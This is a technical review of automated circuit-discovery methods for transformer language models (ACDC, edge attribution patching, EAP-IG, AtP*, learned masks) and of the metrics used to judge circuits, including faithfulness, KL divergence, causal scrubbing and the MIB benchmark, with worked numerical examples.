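ACDC keeps each removal in place during later tests, so the order of the tests can affect the result. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the second could still produce the output, and then had to keep the second. The resulting circuit gives the right output but contains only half of the mechanism.

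The threshold also limits only the damage from each removal, not the total, so many small losses can add up. This happens in the docstring task, where a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next variable. Two other researchers had already found a circuit for this task by hand.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
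| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the higher threshold, ACDC found nearly the same circuit as the human researchers. But both of these circuits have a negative logit difference, so on average they favour a wrong variable name, whereas the full model favours the right one. The larger circuit reproduces the model much better, but it has more than seven times as many edges to interpret.

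ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belong to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they include all five of its component types. That circuit has 262 edges by Conmy and colleagues' count, so ACDC missed about three-quarters of them. On the IOI task, with the threshold τ set to 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had reported. It found the negative name movers only when Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to about 0.004, and then it also returned many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

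Conmy and colleagues ran each method at many settings so that they could compare methods without choosing one threshold. At each setting, they recorded the share of hand-found edges the method recovered and the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a method that separates the two groups perfectly. ACDC's AUC was 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on Greater-Than when it used KL divergence, but 0.59 and 0.46 when it used each task's own score. The search that found the 68 edges used the task's own score, so its success depended on a well-chosen threshold.

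A task score is riskier than KL divergence because a circuit can score higher than the full model. In some IOI searches, the circuit reached a logit difference above 15, while the full model's is about 4. A circuit that outperforms the model in this way is a poor description of it. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's probabilities, including those that raise the task score.

These comparisons assume that the hand-found circuits are correct, but Conmy and colleagues warn that they probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. For a more certain reference, they tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that the program Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold with activations ablated to zero. When activations from corrupted inputs were used instead, its AUC was only 0.68 for one circuit and 0.20 for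 the other.

ACDC is slow because it runs all the prompts again for every edge. The IOI search in GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor, with 50 prompts and a simplified graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

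ACDC tests each edge in a separate run, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so it is too slow for large models. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced the separate runs with an estimate. They overstate the problem when they say that the number of runs ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

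Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as one changes an activation slightly. Let e be the value an edge carries in the clean run, e′ its value in the corrupted run, and L(e) the score as a function of that value, with everything else as in the clean run. The true effect of patching the edge is L(e′) − L(e). If L were a straight line, its slope at e would be enough to calculate L(e′). In general this gives only a first-order approximation:

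L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

effect of patching ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

For an edge from component u to component v, e′ − e is the change in u's output, and ∂L/∂e is the gradient of the score with respect to v's input. Both are vectors, so the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

One run on the corrupted input and one on the clean input supply the outputs of all the components. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when a model is trained, supplies the gradients at all their inputs. After these three passes, each edge costs only one multiplication of vectors. For 1,000 pairs of prompts, EAP needs 3,000 passes. Exact patching needs a separate patched run for every edge and every pair, which comes to about 32.5 million runs in GPT-2 small. (Méloux and colleagues' figure of 65 million counts two runs per edge, but the unpatched run is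 the same for all edges.)

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring tasks. EAP agreed better with the hand-found circuits on two of the three, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the other. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the effects of patching, and not accurately. On the docstring task, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects, and the fitted line suggested that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the outlying edges from their clean to their corrupted values, the score followed a curve that flattened out, so extending a straight line from the clean end, as EAP does, overestimates the change.

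Agreement with a hand-found circuit is also weak evidence that a circuit works. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit and ran it on its own. They measured its faithfulness, which is the circuit's change in task score between corrupted and clean input divided by the full model's change, so 1 is a perfect match. The EAP circuit for IOI scored 0, and the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than scored 0.51.

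### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

EAP can also miss an important edge completely. Suppose the score depends on an activation x through f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. Let x be 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Patching lowers the score from f(2) = 1 to f(0) = 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so EAP's estimate is (0 − 2) · 0 = 0.

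Hanna and colleagues corrected this with integrated gradients, an established method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the corrupted and clean values, instead of using the gradient at the clean end. In the example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the correct effect, 0.5 · 2 = 1.

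Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts, since one can't blend the words themselves. With x for the clean embeddings, x′ for the corrupted ones and m for the number of steps, the blends are:

x′ + (k/m) · (x − x′), for k = 1, 2, …, m

The model runs forward and backward on each blend. The score of an edge from u to v is the change in u's output, multiplied by the average of the m gradients at v's input. With m = 1, the only blend is the clean input and the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP, and found that three worked nearly as well. In the example with min(x, 1), five steps put x at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 2/5 and the estimate is 2/5 · 2 = 0.8.

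They also tried averaging the gradients on just the clean and corrupted inputs, with no blends. In the example, this happens to give exactly 1 because the bend in the function lies halfway between the two values. On real tasks, the simple average did almost as well as EAP-IG, which beat it on only one of six tasks.

Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can use KL divergence as its score. On an unpatched clean run, the KL divergence is between the model's output and itself, so it is 0. Because this is the lowest possible value, the gradient is also 0, and EAP would give every edge a score of 0. The gradient is not 0 on the blended inputs that EAP-IG uses.

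In a real network, however, EAP-IG doesn't give the exact patching effect, even with many steps. Patching changes one edge in the clean run, and other components change only in response, whereas blending the embeddings changes every component at once. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. But its scores had a higher correlation with the true effects (above 0.8 on every task), and it ranked the top 50 or so edges more accurately. It ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP did, but most of those edges would never be included in a circuit.

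### AtP*: components that the estimate misses

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching for single components instead of edges. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, far too many to patch one by one. They therefore ranked all components by estimated effect and patched only the highest-ranked ones. Patching reveals when an estimate was too high, but a component whose estimate is too low may never be tested. So they looked for causes of large underestimates and found two.

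One cause is the softmax function, which an attention head uses to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When one position already has almost all the weight, a small change in the query or key hardly changes the weights, so the gradient is close to 0. A corrupted query may still shift the weight to another position. This is the same problem as in min(x, 1), but Kramár and colleagues solve it differently, by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what happens after that. For all the queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

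The other cause is cancellation. A component's direct effect and its indirect effect, through later components, can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1, an error of only 5%, the estimated total is 0 and the component falls to the bottom of the ranking. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues run an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A component whose effects cancel in the ordinary calculation will usually get a larger estimate when one of the routes is blocked.

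They call the method with both corrections AtP\*, and tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, most of the improvement for attention components came from recalculating the attention weights. The correction for cancellation fixed the ranking of three neurons that the original method had ranked much too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, and the correction helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

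Neither correction guarantees that every important component is found. Kramár and colleagues therefore set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. They use the difference to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component they have missed. The calculation assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive.

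### From scores to a connected circuit

To turn edge scores into a circuit, Syed and colleagues sorted the edges by the size of their scores and kept the top n, but these edges may not connect. A head with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted inputs, so it contributes nothing about the clean prompt, and if a head has no outgoing edges, its output isn't used. Hanna and colleagues removed such nodes together with their edges, and repeated this until none remained.

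To lose fewer edges in this way, they build the circuit greedily from the output:

1. Start with only the logits.
2. List every edge outside the circuit that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and the node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

Every node now has an outgoing edge, but some may still lack an incoming one, so the clean-up is necessary. Ignoring the sign matters because some components, such as the negative name movers, lower the score of the right answer. Without them, the circuit would score higher but describe the model less accurately.

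Hanna and colleagues used this procedure to compare circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG with circuits based on exact patching scores. They looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges and had a faithfulness of at least 0.85. EAP and EAP-IG differed most on subject–verb agreement. The clean-up removed every edge from EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits, and EAP needed 1,000 edges before its circuits worked at all. This task depends on the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which EAP had scored too low and EAP-IG ranked highly.

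EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in faithfulness on small Greater-Than circuits, and by 0.2 or more on a task of naming a capital's country. On IOI, with the logit difference as the score, neither method exceeded about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. On a task that requires the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence matched the full model using 2,000 edges, but exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues are wary of this result because the circuit may have scored well by omitting components that hurt the model's performance. Exact patching is also an imperfect standard because it scores each edge separately and can miss edges that matter only in combination.

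EAP-IG still outperformed EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. By then, running the finished circuits to measure their faithfulness took longer than scoring the edges, and Hanna and colleagues limited those tests to 100 examples per task.

### Learned masks

Another approach is to treat the choice of circuit as an optimisation problem and train it by gradient descent, the method that trains the network itself. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1: at 1 it passes on its clean activation, at 0 its corrupted activation, and in between a blend of the two. Training adjusts all the mask values together to minimise:

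KL divergence from the full model + λ · (penalty for the components kept)

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, one rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted this method from Subnetwork Probing, an earlier technique for locating linguistic information in a model, and compared it with ACDC. The adapted method's AUC with KL divergence was about 0.05 lower than ACDC's on each of the three language tasks (0.82 against 0.87 on IOI, for example).

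Training adjusts the masks together, so it can account for how components interact, which separate scores can't do. But the penalty still favours dropping any component that has a substitute. In the toy transformer with two interchangeable heads, mask training, like ACDC, kept only one of them as an input to the MLP block. It also added several unnecessary nodes.

Optimisation can also find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small trained model so that it could no longer perform its task, then searched it for a circuit that would imitate the original model. A search that finds only real mechanisms should fail at this. All the methods did much worse on the scrambled model than on the trained one, but mask training could still reduce the divergence somewhat, especially when the masks replaced activations with zeros.

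Masks on components can't remove a single edge between two components that both stay in the circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) therefore puts the masks on the edges. In the formula for running a circuit on its own, each edge contributes i · z + (1 − i) · z′, where i is fixed at 0 or 1. The method makes i a number that training can adjust. GPT-2 small then has tens of thousands of mask values to learn instead of a few hundred. The method also has to store the outputs of all the components separately, since each later component now reads a different mixture of them.

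### Circuits of sparse features

All these methods can search for smaller units than heads and MLP blocks. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to break up a model's activations into many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a longer vector z of feature values, then uses z to produce a reconstruction of h, written ĥ (*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, 2026). Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The reconstruction is never perfect. If later layers received ĥ in place of h, the errors would build up, and even a circuit containing every feature would not reproduce the model. The graph therefore needs a node for the error, h − ĥ, wherever features replace an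 activation. These error nodes have no interpretation, so any part of the behaviour that passes through them remains unexplained. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found such circuits for subject–verb agreement, for a classifier and for thousands of automatically collected prediction tasks. Removing features that people judged irrelevant to the classifier's task also worked better than removing neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* scores its many nodes with integrated gradients, but blends the activations at each stage of the model instead of the input embeddings, so the number of runs grows with the model's depth. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* considers patching impractical with this many features and instead estimates the connections between them by sparse regression, a statistical method that sets most connections to zero.

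### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Wu, Tonin and Cevher still described EAP-IG as the state of the art in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026). They select edges with Hanna and colleagues' greedy procedure, and their method, conductance-based EAP, differs from EAP-IG only in how it weights the gradients along the path.

*RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a value from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces a network's output back through the layers by rules designed to be less erratic than gradients. On 100 IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, RelP's estimates agreed better with exact patching than attribution patching's did, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks. The paper also tests whole circuits on new sentences, but these tests provide no evidence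 about the early layers. They leave out the first third of each circuit, because components in the early layers often respond to particular words that may not occur in the new sentences.

Researchers also combine fast and slow methods. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone. Hybrid attribution and pruning, a method from 2025, similarly discards most edges by their attribution scores, then trains masks on the rest. This saves a lot of computation, but the second stage can't recover an edge that the first wrongly discarded.

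## 2022–2025: Circuit error and the other scores for reproduction

A search method can return a circuit of almost any size, so researchers need a way to judge how well the result reproduces the model. The simplest score is circuit error. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it for a circuit and a set of n inputs:

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) · sum over x of agree(x)

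Here agree(x) is 1 if the circuit and the model give the same answer to input x, and 0 if they don't. If the answers match on 960 of 1,000 prompts, the circuit error is 0.04.

The formula compares the circuit with the model, not with the correct answer, so the circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes too. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a small error. If a model and a circuit each choose correctly between two names on 80% of prompts, they may fail on the same prompts, which gives a circuit error of 0, or on entirely different ones, which gives 0.4.

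Circuit error also doesn't measure differences in confidence. When "Mary" and "John" share all the probability, a model that gives "Mary" 99% and a circuit that gives it 51% count as agreeing, but a model at 51% and a circuit at 49% count as disagreeing, although their outputs are almost identical.

A useless circuit's error depends on the number of possible answers. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5 with two answers, 0.75 with four, and nearly 1 if any token in the vocabulary can be the answer. An error of 0.25 is therefore unimpressive on a yes-or-no task but much better on a four-way choice. A useless circuit can also have a low error if the model gives one answer most of the time. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of the questions, a circuit that always outputs "yes" has an error of only 0.1.

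For a language model, researchers must also define what counts as an answer. On the IOI task, it could be the more probable of the two names or the most probable token in the vocabulary. They must also choose an ablation, which sets what the rest of the network outputs while the circuit runs, because the circuit has no answers without one. The same set of edges can have a small error under one kind of ablation and a large error under another.

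Méloux and colleagues applied their definition to tiny networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR. They could test every possible input, and they found many circuits with an error of exactly zero. For language models, researchers can only test a sample of the possible inputs. If a circuit and a model agree on all 100 prompts in a random sample, the true error could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

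### KL divergence

Méloux and colleagues mention KL divergence as an alternative to counting disagreements when the inputs are perturbed. Like circuit error, this score, which ACDC uses, measures how far the circuit departs from the model. It compares all the output probabilities, so it reflects differences in confidence. Its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms.

A disagreement always adds to the KL divergence, but the amount depends on how confident the model is. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them a probability of 98%. To disagree, the circuit must give that answer less than 50%, which makes the divergence on this prompt at least 0.60 nats. If the model gives the answer only 73%, a disagreement can add as little as 0.11 nats. If the model gives it 51% and the circuit 49%, the divergence is below 0.001 nats. A circuit could disagree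 with the model on every prompt and still have a KL divergence close to zero, provided that the model gives the two answers nearly equal probability each time.

That situation is unusual. Méloux and colleagues found circuit error and KL divergence highly correlated throughout their 2026 experiments on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and reported only circuit error in the main text. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with KL divergence, so they use differences in probability instead.

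### Faithfulness

Most studies since 2024 report faithfulness, which is based on the task score m, such as the logit difference:

faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(empty) ) / ( m(model) − m(empty) )

The empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If the ablation uses activations from the corrupted input, m(empty) is the model's score on that input. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit scores the same as the empty one, and it has no upper or lower limit. A circuit that leaves out components such as the negative name movers can score well above 1, and a circuit that favours the wrong answer can score below 0.

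Wang and colleagues had used the gap between the two scores rather than a ratio. Such a gap is hard to interpret without knowing the model's own score, and one can't compare it with a gap in probability on another task. A ratio removes the units, but it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues looked at prompts on which a circuit's faithfulness was extremely far from 1, although the circuit did well on average. They attributed these values mainly to the definition of faithfulness, because the denominator is near zero when the model's score barely changes between corrupted and clean input.

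### Two circuits that the scores rank in opposite orders

Suppose a model is tested on four prompts with two possible answers each, and the corrupted score is 0 on every prompt. The model's logit differences are 4, 4, 1 and −1, so it gets the last prompt wrong. Circuit A has a logit difference of 2 on every prompt. Circuit B has half the model's logit difference on each prompt.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Faithfulness | Circuit error | KL divergence |
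|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Circuit B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

Circuit A has perfect faithfulness because its average output equals the model's. Its output is 2 below the model's on each of the first two prompts and 1 and 3 above it on the others, so the differences cancel. But A gives the same output for every prompt, so it can't explain why the model's output varies. Circuit B reproduces the pattern of the model's answers, including the mistake, at half the strength. B is the better circuit by both circuit error and KL divergence.

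To compute the KL divergence, we first convert each logit difference d into a probability for the correct answer, 1/(1 + e^−d). On the fourth prompt, the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 27%, while circuit A assigns it 88%. This prompt contributes more than 80% of circuit A's total divergence.

The ranking also depends on when we average. Faithfulness in the table is one mean divided by another. If we instead calculate faithfulness for each prompt and then average, circuit A scores 0.5, 0.5, 2 and −2, for a mean of 0.25, while circuit B scores 0.5 every time and so ranks higher. If we first discard the prompt that the model gets wrong, as many studies do, A's mean rises to 1 and its circuit error falls to 0. Two papers can therefore both report "faithfulness" and rank the same two circuits in opposite orders.

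### Causal scrubbing

Scores of this kind compare outputs but don't test whether the components inside the circuit do what researchers claim. In 2022, the research organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as an algorithm for evaluating claims about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

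Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a model as a statement about which activations one can swap without changing the behaviour. Suppose we claim that the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit signal only the position of the first "John". Then their output on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be interchangeable with their output on "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ring to", because the repeated name is in the same position. The test has four steps:

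1. For each component in the circuit, state which property of the input its activation carries.
2. Replace the activation with one from a randomly chosen input that has the same value of that property. Choose the inputs for different components separately.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from arbitrary inputs.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

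Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, so the inputs to a replaced component are replaced in the same way. In an ordinary circuit test, all components inside the circuit process the same clean prompt, and only those outside receive other activations. Causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit, which should preserve the behaviour only if the claims about the components are right. Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions are similar, but they mostly test whether swaps change the output in a predicted way, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether swaps leave it unchanged.

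Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or not. The first hypothesis about induction treated each induction head as matching single tokens. It recovered only 35% of the model's performance, according to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of reading notes on the work. A revised hypothesis, which let the attention depend on three consecutive tokens and made some other changes, recovered 86%. So the first hypothesis was incomplete, although it is close to the standard description of an induction head.

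A high score on this test means little unless the hypothesis is specific. The hypothesis that every activation matters in full detail allows no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the performance without explaining anything. The score is also an average over inputs, so gains on some inputs can hide losses on others, as happens with circuit A.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. They applied the tests to six circuits that researchers had already used to benchmark search algorithms.

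The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often. The circuit fails if the share of prompts on which its task score is higher than the model's differs from one half by clearly more than 0.1.

In the independence test, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit and ran the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. To check this, they measured the dependence between the two sets of scores and compared it with the dependence after randomly shuffling the pairs.

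The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. To measure how much a useless edge can affect the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new edges and recorded the change. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the task. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the evidence shows that more than 10% of these random removals have at least as large an effect as removing that edge. They used a 5% significance level and corrected for testing many edges.

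| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. No circuit from a trained model passes the equivalence test. The two that pass at least one test come from very small transformers, while both GPT-2 circuits fail all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

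The equivalence test has the same weakness as a comparison of averages. If the four prompts in the worked example stood for equal parts of a large dataset, Circuit A would pass because it would score higher than the model on half of the prompts and lower on the other half. Circuit B would fail because it would score higher on only a quarter of them, even though it always gives the same answer as the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not contradict the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

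They also devised two easier tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits rather than with an ideal. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Even random circuits this large can be easy to beat. If a behaviour depends on 50 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 0.9, it includes all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. Beating random circuits therefore shows that the search found something relevant to the task, but not that it found the right set of edges.

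The other test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random edges from outside the circuit. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing only the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

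### MIB: Comparing methods over many circuit sizes

These tests judge a finished circuit. To compare search methods, one has to deal with the fact that each method can produce circuits of different sizes, and larger circuits usually match the model better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 100%. It then summarises the curve in two scores, where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges:

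CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores because researchers had been using the word for two different aims. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better, suits a search for components that help the model perform the task. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best, suits an explanation of everything the model does on the task, including what lowers the model's performance.

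Including an attention head or MLP block in a circuit counts as including all of its outgoing edges, and including one of the d dimensions of its output counts as including 1/d of those edges. This allows comparisons between circuits of edges, nodes and neurons.

The benchmark has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small can do only IOI, while Llama can do all four tasks. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, because the choice of corruption largely determines what the task is. A private test set guards against overfitting, and its IOI sentences contain names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

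A fifth model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known IOI circuit, allows a check that doesn't depend on faithfulness. They report how well a method's scores separate the circuit's true edges from the others, where 1 is perfect and random scores should give about 0.5. The last column of the table gives this figure, and the other columns give CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC (easy), Llama | Known circuit |
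|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks on edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
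| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended embeddings first overall, but its lead in CMD is small. It averages 0.068 over the eleven combinations of task and model, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP. Circuits of whole nodes do badly because every node adds all of its outgoing edges to the count.

Exact patching does surprisingly poorly outside GPT-2 small, and on the known circuit it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is so slow, which may partly explain the poor results. Scoring each edge separately could also matter, although the learned masks, which consider many edges at once, weren't the best method either.

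Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Half of the range of k lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%, and only a fiftieth lies below 2%, where Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 5% of the edges or fewer, but matched the model perfectly with 10% or more, its CMD would be about 0.07, better than the best result on multiple-choice questions in Llama, 0.09. Circuits that recover nothing at any size up to 50% and everything at 100% get a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly what random scores get on most tasks.

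### What the benchmark rewards

A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, but CPR can be higher than this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. EAP-IG with blended embeddings has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, so on average its circuits changed the logit difference about three times as much as the whole model did. Its CMD on the same task and model is 0.04. Different circuits must have produced the two numbers, since a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. Probably the CPR circuits contain the edges with the highest positive scores, and the CMD circuits contain those with the largest absolute scores.

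Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. One team averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP with those from trained edge masks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but left CMD unchanged at 0.03. Another team recalculated the scores on repeated samples of the training prompts and discarded edges that were helpful in some samples and harmful in others. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, which leaves little room for improvement on this task by this measure. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP.

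RelP, which replaces gradients with relevance scores, also does well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested it on the five Llama tasks, counting the two levels of ARC separately. RelP's CMD was the best on three and the second best on the other two.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. These components have large scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues intended CMD to reward finding such components, since they recommend it for finding strong effects in either direction. Both descriptions can be true, depending on the size of the circuit. If a small circuit contains a negative name mover but lacks some of the heads it normally counteracts, the circuit's logit difference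 will be too low. Once the circuit is large enough to include those heads, the negative name mover brings its logit difference closer to the model's. The objection therefore applies most to small circuits, which have little weight in the area that CMD measures.

### Pass marks in use

To choose a single circuit, recent studies usually take the smallest one that reaches a fixed level of faithfulness. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) set this level at 85% in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, as Hanna and colleagues did. In this task, the model continues phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The score is the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. Qwen 3 4B reached 85% with 1.74% of its edges, while GPT-2 small,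 Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B required between 7% and 13%.

These figures apply only to pairs of phrases on which the model favours people after the first phrase and things after the second. Each of the four models did so on 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs, and Punzo and colleagues discarded the rest. They calculated faithfulness for each pair and averaged the results. To find the circuits, they also required the model's score to differ by more than 0.5 between the two phrases, which keeps the denominator away from zero. For comparison, they tested circuits of the same size made of randomly chosen edges, whose faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points lower.

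Wu and colleagues instead calculate each prompt's distance from perfect faithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, and choose a circuit size at which the average over 1,000 prompts is below 0.2. Deviations in both directions count, so overshooting on one prompt can't offset falling short on another, as it can under the 85% minimum. On the three prompts that the model gets right in the worked example, circuit A passes the 85% minimum with an average faithfulness of 1, but fails the 0.2 limit because its average distance from 1 is 0.67. Circuit B fails both, although it gives the same answer as the model every time.

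## 2023–2024: Scores that depend on how the rest of the network is removed

Before testing a circuit against such a limit, researchers have to choose what will replace the outputs of components outside the circuit. Every replacement influences the result, because later components respond to the values they receive.

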